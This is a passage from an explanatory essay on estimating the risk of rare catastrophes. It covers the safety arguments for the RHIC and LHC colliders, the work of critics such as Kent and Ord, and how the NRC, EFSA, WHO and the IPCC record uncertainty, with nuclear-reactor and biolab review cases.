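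In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's safety report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that gravity in these collisions is far too weak to make a black hole. For vacuum decay they used the cosmic-ray argument, which Hut and Rees had introduced in 1983. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some collide at higher energies than any machine can reach. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while 2 × 10¹¹ were planned at RHIC. If none of the natural collisions caused a disaster, the chance that RHIC would cause one is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

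For strangelets, the report relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it to last long enough to do harm, a collider to be able to make them, and the pieces to have a negative charge so that they attract nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They added that the Moon had survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

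Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the Moon argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. One made at RHIC, where the two beams meet head-on, could be almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. They used the number of supernovae that astronomers see to calculate that the risk was at most 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

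Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that derivation. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which they said would easily overshadow the risk estimate of 2 in a billion. But the two numbers are not comparable until the 0.3% is multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given an error. The product exceeds the risk estimate only if that chance is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

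Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found errors in two safety assessments of RHIC. Dar and colleagues had concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their upper limit on the risk, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, so the chance of at least one would be 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report contained a similar mistake, describing a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed such remarks from their report and made clear that they relied on theory. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

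The limits were also weaker than they looked, although this did not affect the theoretical arguments. Kent noted that the Moon limits assume an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, which would still have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. Requiring 95% confidence would triple each limit. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) had already found several ways both groups' limits could fail. One, described in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), is that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They would then decay in space before reaching a star but could still destroy the Earth if a collider made them.

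Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people would find a long record of survival behind them even if planet-destroying disasters were common, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. They tried to avoid this bias by using the Earth's age. They reasoned that if such disasters were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years, and that accelerators add a risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

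Ord and colleagues cited this episode as proof that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety report. They treated the flaw as fixed but warned that the correction might also contain errors. Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argued that it did contain one. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving any given period is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's date of formation is no evidence about the rate. This objection is weakest for vacuum decay, which could also destroy a region of space before any planets formed there. But Tegmark and Bostrom also assumed that such collisions happen at least a thousand times more often in nature than in colliders, and Kent replied that the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only ten.

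### Black holes and dense stars

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, collides protons at much higher energies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated in the official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. They also used RHIC's results to test assumptions in the Moon argument. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei, followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei, so iron on the Moon was a reasonable substitute for gold in a collider.

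The main worry at the LHC was black holes, which the machine might produce if space has extra dimensions. Here too speed weakens the simple comparison, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a series of arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

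1. Quantum theory implies that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, through the process known as Hawking radiation.
2. If they did not evaporate, most would start with an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived.
3. If they somehow lost their charge but remained stable, their growth would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to do serious damage to the Earth.
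4. Above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The ranges in the last two steps overlap, so they leave no distance at which the Earth would be in danger but white dwarfs would be safe. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide another check. Their magnetic fields keep many cosmic rays away, so Giddings and Mangano considered black holes made in a companion star or by neutrinos, which magnetic fields don't deflect. At every step they chose the assumption least favourable to safety.

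Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, accepted the technical results of Giddings and Mangano but disputed their starting assumptions. He used another model, in which black holes give off harmful radiation as they absorb matter but leave no trace that astronomers would have seen. Giddings and Mangano published a critical reply. The dispute was about whether the model was adequate, so checking the arithmetic could not settle it.

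Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it sufficient. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X | not-A) × P(not-A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They found no plausible numbers that met the limit without substantial further argument, and concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word".

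### What a second argument adds

The remedy they favoured most was to have other people repeat the calculations and to find separate arguments for the same conclusion. Return to the report of 1 in a billion and add a second argument that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Keep the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 if both fail. The benefit then depends on whether they tend to fail together:

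| Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | Chance that both fail | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 101 in a billion |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 in a billion |

This is the common-cause problem that affected the laboratory's air filters. Kent warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC's safety are not independent, because deriving a limit from cosmic rays requires assuming some theory about how strangelets form and travel.

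Shared physics can also strengthen a safety argument. A black hole would lose its charge through a process that rests on principles similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles were wrong, black holes would probably keep their charge, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would then count as evidence of safety. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, pointed out that the two processes differ in one respect, so one could conceivably fail without the other.

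When checking the safety of a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov found that Giddings and Mangano had undercounted the black holes that would stay inside the Earth by assuming they all had the lowest possible mass. For the proposed collider, this assumption would have left out between a third and a half of them. The LHC conclusion does not depend on that count. But for the new collider, the evidence from stars ruled out stable charged black holes and only some of the neutral ones, so the LHC argument does not automatically cover a more powerful machine.

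Later physics weakened one of the layers when some theorists proposed that an evaporating black hole could trigger vacuum decay. If they are right, Hawking radiation, the first line of defence against black holes, becomes a source of danger. *Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) acknowledges the alarming implication for the LHC and relies instead on the cosmic-ray argument. Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, used the same reasoning to rule out some theories of extra dimensions. In the process they re-estimated the number of past collisions between cosmic rays of the highest energies and got a few thousand, where Hut and Rees had got about 100,000. The cosmic-ray argument survives an error of that size, but Tegmark and Bostrom's selection effect also weakens it for vacuum decay.

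### Guessing the risk behind a flaw

An error could mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. Ord and colleagues accepted this in general but replied that almost any alternative to a near-zero figure is higher. In the one-in-a-billion example, the possibility of a flaw can lower the total by at most 0.1%, even if the risk is zero when the argument is flawed, but it can raise the total by a factor of up to a million.

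A second objection is that no argument can escape this doubt, including theirs. They accepted the point and applied the formula to their own argument. With a 90% chance that readers should take reports at face value and a 10% chance that 1 in a million is right, the risk is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. The argument also doesn't forbid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how that could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky.

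The hardest objection to answer is that the total changes almost in proportion to P(X | not-A), which is a guess. If the reader in the example changes that guess from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the total rises to 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million, it falls to 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues conceded that "we really have very little idea" of the value of P(X | not-A) for the LHC.

The guess about the risk if the argument fails can be based on what readers would have believed without it. Jaffe and colleagues observed that the assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray limits would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If those limits failed, all four conditions for a dangerous strangelet would still have to hold. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance that all four hold is 0.01%, well below the 0.15% in the LHC illustration. At 20% each, it is 0.16%, just above that figure.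 These percentages are also guesses, but physicists can debate each one separately.

The two guesses also have to refer to the same kind of flaw. Kent's 2003 paper misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, and the error went uncorrected until 2015 without affecting the paper's argument. A reader who counts such errors as flaws will get a high P(not-A), but must then use a very low P(X | not-A), because most of them are harmless. Combining the rate of minor errors with the danger from a theory being wrong would exaggerate the risk.

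### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Later discussions distinguish confidence inside an argument from confidence outside it. The one-in-a-billion figure expresses confidence inside the argument because it assumes that every premise is true. Confidence outside the argument also depends on how often people have been wrong when they felt equally sure of similar arguments. A person might find each step of a proof compelling and still doubt that they could produce a thousand such proofs without a mistake.

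Some very small probabilities can still be justified. Ord and colleagues cited lotteries, which depend on people being able to predict chances below one in a million. Someone may be far more likely to misunderstand a lottery's rules than to win with a given ticket, but such a mistake is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other. P(X | not-A) is therefore about as small as P(X | A), and the doubt barely changes the estimate. A flaw in a safety argument is more worrying when it could hide a way for the catastrophe to happen, as the omission of a reaction did at Castle Bravo.

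The outside estimate of how often safety arguments fail depends on which past arguments count as similar. Retracted biomedical papers suggest that one argument in a few hundred fails. Earlier collider reports suggest a much higher rate, since critics found mistakes or gaps in several of them. But none of those mistakes revealed a real danger, and a handful of reports is far too few to show whether one mistake in 1,000 would reveal one.

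## How official guidance records uncertainty

Kent could find the mistakes in the collider safety reports because the physicists had published their reasoning. Several agencies now require assessors to record their uncertainties as openly as their results. Their requirements differ, largely because the assessments inform different decisions. The NRC approves or rejects changes at a particular reactor. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises officials who decide what people may sell as food or spray on crops. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises research for governments and leaves the decisions to them.

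### Reactors: doubts that could change the decision

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), usually called NUREG-1855, is the NRC's procedure for nuclear plants. The 2017 version is still the latest on the NRC's index page, which the agency updated in August 2026. The procedure applies when a plant's operator wants to make a change and uses a PRA to argue that the added risk is acceptable. The operator compares the estimated risk with a numerical limit called an acceptance guideline.

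Missing scenarios are usually addressed first. If the PRA omits a known hazard, such as earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, the operator can add it, narrow the proposed change so that the hazard no longer matters, or try to show that the omission is harmless. The most cautious way to show this is a bounding analysis, which has to demonstrate that even the worst credible outcome would barely affect the result. Omitting the laboratory's infected-worker pathway would fail this test, because the staff thought that such a pathway could cause 1,000 outbreaks per million years, against a limit of 10.

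A bounding analysis can't cover pathways that nobody has thought of. For those, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring after the change. They do not ask for a probability, so the record has no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

To account for parameter uncertainty, the operator assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, runs these distributions through the model and reports the distribution of results. NRC reviewers mainly compare the mean of that distribution with the guideline. They still classify the result by its mean if the mean is below the guideline but the 95th percentile is near or above it.

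Mistakes about parameters can also cause analysts to leave out scenarios. A plant model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts commonly discard those with an estimated frequency below a cut-off, for example one in a billion per year. If they ignore the state-of-knowledge correlation, they underestimate how often similar parts fail together and may discard some combinations that belong in the model.

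For model uncertainty, NUREG-1855 does not use a weighted logic tree. The operator lists the places where experts have no agreed approach and records four things about each:

- the part of the PRA that it affects
- the approach or assumption chosen
- the effect on the PRA
- whether the choice is deliberately cautious.

The operator then reruns the PRA with credible alternatives to the assumption. If any of these results reaches or exceeds the guideline, the assumption is *key*, and the operator must justify or compensate for it.

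Analysts do not have to consider alternatives if they use a consensus model, which is one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. This saves a lot of work on routine questions, but wide use is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, engineers used a published relationship to estimate the maximum size of earthquakes off north-east Japan, and it was wrong.

The amount of justification needed depends on how close the result is to the guideline. Drouin and colleagues distinguish four regimes: well below the guideline, closer but not challenging it, challenging it, and clearly above it. In the first, a qualitative argument that the uncertainties do not affect the decision is generally enough. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the estimate is roughly right, but a model that omits an important pathway will also produce a low number and so receive less scrutiny.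 The separate check for missing hazards guards against this only if somebody has thought of the hazard.

Drouin and colleagues summarise an application that EPRI invented to illustrate the procedure. A plant's operator wants to keep a cooling system out of service for up to seven days instead of three, for maintenance while the reactor is running. The first calculation shows that the risk could exceed the guideline. The analysts remove some excess caution from the fire analysis and add compensatory measures, and the result then meets the guideline. When alternative models show that the risk could again exceed it, the analysts identify further measures.

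Each of these steps is reasonable, but an operator has a much stronger motive to look for overly cautious assumptions when the first result is too high. Errors that make the result too low may remain because nobody needs to find them. A reviewer could spot this pattern by comparing the first and last results, but the operator does not have to submit the first one.

Recorded assumptions can also become commitments. Before a reactor is built, analysts cannot walk through it or interview its staff, so they assume that the builders will follow the drawings. Drouin and colleagues warn applicants to expect the regulator to hold them to such assumptions as the design progresses. Some assessments of AI systems keep similar assumption logs. For expert judgement, Drouin and colleagues refer readers to other documents, including the earthquake procedure, which has graded levels of formal review.

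### Food safety: one probability and a list of exceptions

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires EFSA's assessors to list the uncertainties in every scientific assessment, quantify the combined effect of as many as they can, and describe the rest. According to EFSA's *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026), a preliminary review of the agency's older guidance found it still valid.

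EFSA requires less documentation of uncertainty for routine assessments. When toxicologists extrapolate from animals to people, for example, they often divide the dose by a default factor of 100 to cover differences between species and between individuals. EFSA treats that uncertainty as already covered, so assessors record only departures from the standard method, such as a badly reported study. If they find none, they can say so in one sentence.

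In other assessments, assessors first word the question so that a study could, in principle, settle it. For example, they would replace "Is the laboratory safe?" with "Will an infection from the laboratory cause at least 100 cases in the city next year?" They then look for uncertainties in the inputs and methods. Benford and colleagues provide a checklist that includes missing studies, excluded factors and dependence between sources, but advise against spending long on deciding which category an uncertainty belongs to. This is a practical response to the problem with the three layers, where an uncertainty can change category whenever someone revises the model.

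The strictest rule is that assessors may not describe an uncertainty as negligible, minor or unlikely if they say they cannot quantify it, because anyone who can say that much knows something about its size. They must instead include it in the probability, at least roughly. If the laboratory's staff would call an unnoticed infection "unlikely", they should give the figure they have in mind, such as 5%.

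If assessors can't say anything about the size of an uncertainty, they have to record where it arises, why they couldn't quantify it, what they assumed instead and how it could be reduced. For example, they might write that nobody tests the staff for infection, that the estimate assumes no unnoticed cases, and that regular blood tests would help. Their conclusion then becomes conditional, such as "about 12 outbreaks per million years, if no worker carries the virus home unnoticed". Readers are much less likely to misread this than a figure of 12 with a paragraph on limitations forty pages later.

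Benford and colleagues hold that, in theory, people can give a probability for any well-defined question. Refsgaard and colleagues argue instead that numerical probabilities make sense only when all the possible outcomes are known, and that assessors should otherwise describe scenarios or admit ignorance. This disagreement matters less for the laboratory, because an outbreak either happens next year or does not, so the outcomes are known even if some of the pathways are not. The staff can therefore state a probability without breaking Refsgaard's rule, though the estimate may be poor because the probability depends partly on the unknown pathways.

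Like the NRC, EFSA leaves unknown unknowns out of the analysis. Its assessors don't have to mention them in each report, on the grounds that every scientific assessment has the same limitation. All assessments do have it, but it matters far more for a new technology than for a new pesticide, because many pesticides have already been assessed.

### Chemicals: stopping when the answer is good enough

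Full analyses of this kind take a lot of work. WHO's 2008 guidance on exposure to chemicals, written under its International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), limits that work by using four tiers. An assessor begins with a screening calculation based on cautious default values. If that does not settle the question, the assessor moves to a qualitative tier, rating each source of uncertainty as low, medium or high, and also rating the knowledge behind it and the subjectivity of the choices involved. In the third tier, the assessor tries different fixed values to see how the result changes, and in the fourth, the assessor uses probability distributions.

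The tiers resemble Paté-Cornell's levels, except that the assessor goes only as far as the decision requires. The same tiers apply to parameters, models and scenarios. A laboratory that met its limit using cautious values for every step could stop at the first tier, though those values would not account for a pathway missing from the calculation.

WHO's companion document, *Guidance document on evaluating and expressing uncertainty in hazard characterization, 2nd edition* (2017), covers how harmful a given dose is. WHO distributes it with a spreadsheet, APROBA, that does the probabilistic calculation. The second edition, which is the current one, corrects a calculation error in the first. Even specialists in uncertainty make the arithmetic mistakes that Ord and colleagues worried about, and publishing the calculation makes them easier to find.

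### Climate: separate scales for confidence and likelihood

The IPCC assesses thousands of studies by other researchers and cannot rerun the models behind each finding, so it grades its findings with standard words. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), its three working groups used these words differently in the 2007 assessment. The physical scientists mostly stated likelihoods, the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, and the group on reducing emissions used a qualitative approach.

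Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave all three groups the same two scales, which the IPCC kept for its Sixth Assessment:

- **Confidence** runs from very low to very high. It expresses how well founded a finding is, given the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the agreement among experts. It is not a probability.
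- **Likelihood** is a probability in words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The terms for unlikely events mirror these, down to "exceptionally unlikely", which means at most 1%.

The second scale is too coarse for rare catastrophes. An outbreak from the laboratory is "exceptionally unlikely" in any given year whether its probability is 2, 62 or 10,000 per million, although the last is a thousand times the limit of 10 per million. Authors can give a number instead of a word, and they need to do so for events this rare.

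The four procedures divide the layers of uncertainty as follows:

| | Parameter | Model | Known gap in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Distribution for the result, judged by its mean | List of assumptions, rerun with alternatives | Add it, or show that it is harmless |
| EFSA | Part of one overall probability | In the same probability, or described without implying a size | Same as for models |
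| WHO | Rating, range of values or distribution, depending on the tier | Same tiers | Same tiers |
| IPCC | Likelihood term or numerical range | Mostly through the confidence level | Mostly through the confidence level |

An NRC reviewer can trace a doubt about a model to a particular assumption and see how much it matters, whereas an IPCC finding comes with only a confidence level, such as medium, and readers have to look in the underlying chapter for the reason.

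### Grading the knowledge behind a number

Two numbers can have the same value and range but very different support. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed a notation to record this difference, called NUSAP after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the ordinary parts of a measurement. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, for example that an estimate is probably optimistic. The pedigree is a set of scores, usually from 0 to 4, for how people produced the number.

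A common version of the pedigree scores four criteria. *Proxy* is how closely the quantity measured matches the quantity of interest. *Empirical basis* is scored from 0 (crude speculation) to 4 (a large sample of direct measurements). *Method* is how well established the technique is, and *validation* is how far anyone has checked the result against independent data.

Here is how the laboratory's staff might record the chance that an escaped virus spreads, first in the style of NUREG-1855 and then in NUSAP. The laboratory and the scores are invented.

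| Scheme | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1855 | Part affected | Last branch of the event tree |
| | Assumption | 1 escape in 100 starts an outbreak |
| | Effect of an alternative | If every escape spreads, the frequency rises from about 2 to 100 per million years |
| | Deliberately cautious? | No |
| | Key? | Yes, because the limit is 10 per million |
| NUSAP | Numeral and unit | 0.01 outbreaks per escape |
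| | Spread | 0.0033 to 0.03 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| | Assessment | Probably optimistic |
| | Pedigree | Proxy 2, empirical basis 1, method 1, validation 0 |

The first entry shows that the assumption could reverse the decision, but not that it rests on little more than an educated guess. The second shows how weak the evidence is but omits the rival model and the limit. Neither entry includes the infected worker, because both start from a number already in the tree.

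The earlier calculations gave each of the laboratory's three steps an equal share of the variance, but their pedigree scores can differ. Suppose the rate of broken containers comes from years of maintenance records and scores 4, 3, 3 and 2. Its total is 12 out of 16, compared with 4 for the chance of spread. The staff then have much more reason to distrust the error factor on the chance of spread. For this sort of reason, Benford and colleagues mention NUSAP as a way to decide which uncertainties deserve closer analysis.

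Adding up the scores is questionable, however, because the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, and a good score for method can hide a complete lack of validation. Reporting the four scores separately is safer.

In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Flage and Aven (2009) offered a simpler rating that doesn't allow such trade-offs. The knowledge behind a probability is strong only if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the phenomena are well understood. It is weak if any of the four is badly lacking, and moderate in between. The knowledge behind the chance of spread is clearly weak, as it is for most of the inputs that matter in estimates of rare catastrophes, which limits how much the rating can distinguish between them.

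The rating is more useful when the estimate is compared with a limit. In *Practical implications of the new risk perspectives*, Aven (2013) proposed that an estimate far below the limit should not be enough for approval if the knowledge behind it is weak. This rule would address the weakness in the NRC's four regimes.

### How people read the IPCC's words

Readers also need to understand a record of uncertainty as its writers intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities the words in sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when people could consult its table of definitions. The answers were more accurate when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

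*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants' interpretations were again too close to 50%, and printing the numerical ranges again reduced this error.

Some of that pull towards the middle may be an artefact, because someone who misunderstands "at least 90%" has far more room to guess too low than too high, so careless answers alone would move the average that way. Still, printing the range beside the word takes almost no effort, and it helped in both studies. It is unclear whether it would help with chances of one in a million, since the terms in these experiments referred to much larger probabilities.

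Experts also depart from the official definitions of likelihood terms. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines. The probability ranges these respondents gave for likelihood terms only partly agreed with the definitions, and were wider when a term came with medium confidence than with high confidence. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than other respondents and followed it more often.

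Aven and Renn (2015) criticized the scales themselves. *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC Reports on Climate Change* argues that the IPCC defines risk too narrowly and its concepts too loosely. In particular, it is unclear how IPCC authors should combine the likelihood and confidence scales. "Likely" with medium confidence could mean that the probability is at least 66% but based on thin evidence, or that the 66% is itself in doubt.

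Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018) suggested an answer in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, where the same evidence supports a narrow range with low confidence and wider ranges with higher confidence. For the laboratory, the staff might report about 2 outbreaks per million years with low confidence. They could report 2 to 100, which covers both transmission models, with medium confidence, and 2 to 1,100, which also allows for the infected worker, with high confidence. A decision-maker with more at stake would use a wider range.

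This makes the two scales consistent, and the authors Kause and colleagues surveyed already seemed to read them roughly this way. But it doesn't specify how much evidence "medium" requires. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite complaints that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence levels often come from expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat. Two teams could therefore follow the rules, read the same studies and report different levels of confidence.

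### Records that others can check

A good record allows someone who wasn't involved to redo the work. A reader with the NUREG-1855 entry above can put in a different chance of spread and see whether the laboratory still passes, which isn't possible with only the final figure of 2 per million.

A complete record of uncertainty has to be kept during the work. Refsgaard and colleagues complain that modellers usually analyse uncertainty only after building the model and fitting it to data. They recommend starting when the modeller and client first define the problem, and reviewing the uncertainties at every later stage. By the end, a modeller may have forgotten that the event tree could have been drawn differently, and so leave that choice off the list of assumptions.

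The laboratory's staff could fill in every field correctly and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance of spread. A second team checking the file would confirm the multiplication but might well accept the same educated guess. A high pedigree doesn't guarantee a good estimate either, although it is reasonable to expect good estimates more often when the pedigree is high. Researchers could test this on common events by checking whether the true value falls outside the stated range more often when the pedigree is low. They could do this within a few years for broken containers, but not for outbreaks.

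## Peer review and independent repeat assessments

Outsiders can check a risk estimate by reviewing its reasoning, or by analysing the same plant themselves and comparing results. A reviewer may notice a bad assumption that everyone on the original team shared. A repeat assessment shows how much the result depends on who does the analysis, which nobody can learn from a single assessment, however well documented.

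### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a severe nuclear accident from event trees and fault trees. Stephen Hanauer, a safety expert at the Atomic Energy Commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The team, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They thought this was right to within a factor of 5, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. The study is still influential, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example for estimating the risks of AI.

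After a long controversy, the NRC appointed a committee of seven in 1977, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. Some members had criticised the study, some had defended it and some had taken no part. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

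Their clearest example concerns control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail in a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1 rod failure in 100 has a cause that disables every rod, all three fail 1 time in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two results:

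√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have been 1 in 2 million, 500 times the published figure. The team mishandled model uncertainty. They had two models of how rods fail, and they used a formula in which an implausibly low figure from one cancelled most of the risk from the other. In a logic tree, even a 10% weight on the common-cause model would give 1 in 10 million, 100 times the published figure.

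The effect on the whole shutdown system was probably smaller. In 659 reactor-years, tests had found such a system inoperable once, at a reactor in Germany. Lewis and colleagues estimated from this that the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's figure. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that an indefensible method does not always make the final answer wildly wrong.

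The committee also found problems in the other two layers. Some failure rates came from only a few data points, or from equipment outside the nuclear industry. Rasmussen's team had analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump trip that made one type of core melt ten times less likely in the boiling-water reactor the team studied. The committee was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added a negligible amount to the risk.

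The reviewers disagreed about how much the study had missed. Some members thought that unlisted accident sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, since several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced no clear warning of one, except perhaps a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Others had a nagging feeling that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the upper limit set by operating experience.

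The nuclear industry's reviewers were more willing to say whether the estimate was too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than 4 times too low. It also concluded that the error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13. Both reviews therefore found that the team had been overconfident, although they disagreed about the direction of the error.

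Reviewers of the original study could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end, a problem that better records would have prevented. According to an NRC summary of the committee's findings, the study's staff also ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. Lewis and colleagues sympathized somewhat with the staff, because the good comments arrived mixed with many uninformed ones. In response to the findings, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate.

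The study's ranking of accidents proved more useful than its estimates of total risk. The study identified small leaks of coolant, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important contributors to risk, and the committee criticised the NRC for not giving them enough priority. About six months later, all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's replacement, usually called NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Expert panels supplied probability distributions for many of the most uncertain inputs, and analysts sampled from them to produce a range of results for each plant. The NRC also formed a special committee in June 1989 to review the draft. These changes dealt mostly with uncertainty in parameters and disagreements between models. Gaps in the scenarios remained, and a newer NRC project is adding accidents during shutdown, accidents at several reactors at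 once, and radioactive sources other than the reactor core.

### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, for research on foot-and-mouth disease and other animal diseases. Congress withheld construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed the department's risk assessment, which gave the reviewers far more influence than most reviewers have. In 2010 they called the assessment incomplete but "a solid starting point" (Lawrence Journal-World, 2010). The department's own data and methods implied a 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life.

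The department revised its assessment in 2012 and put the chance of a release over the same period at 0.11%. As yearly rates, the two figures are about 1 in 42 and 1 in 46,000, an apparent 1,100-fold drop in risk. The real gap is at least as large, because the earlier figure is for outbreaks and the later one is for releases, which need not cause outbreaks. Supporters of the laboratory credited changes to its design, according to a local radio station's report, KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012).

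The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) accepted that a better design might explain some of the fall. But the reviewers also found mistakes in every layer, and not all in the same direction:

| Layer | Problem | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Assessors assumed that staff would make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere | Too low |
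| Model | Assessors ignored dependence between steps | Too low |
| Scenario | Assessors left out important kinds of human error | Too low |
| Model | Assessors used the wrong kind of ground shaking and ignored the building's strength | Too high |

The department had described many of its values as conservative, but the reviewers thought these values were optimistic. The reviewers warned that modest optimism at several steps can compound into a far lower total risk estimate.

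The disagreement is even larger for everyday operations. In 2010 the two leading pathways, virus carried out on contaminated objects and infection of a worker without breathing protection, were both operational. In 2012 the department concluded that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than operations to cause a release. If there were no other sources, operations would cause a release about once in a million years, and the yearly risk from them would have fallen by a factor of more than 20,000 in two years. Better filters and walls might account for part of that drop, but human error would also have to become extraordinarily rare.

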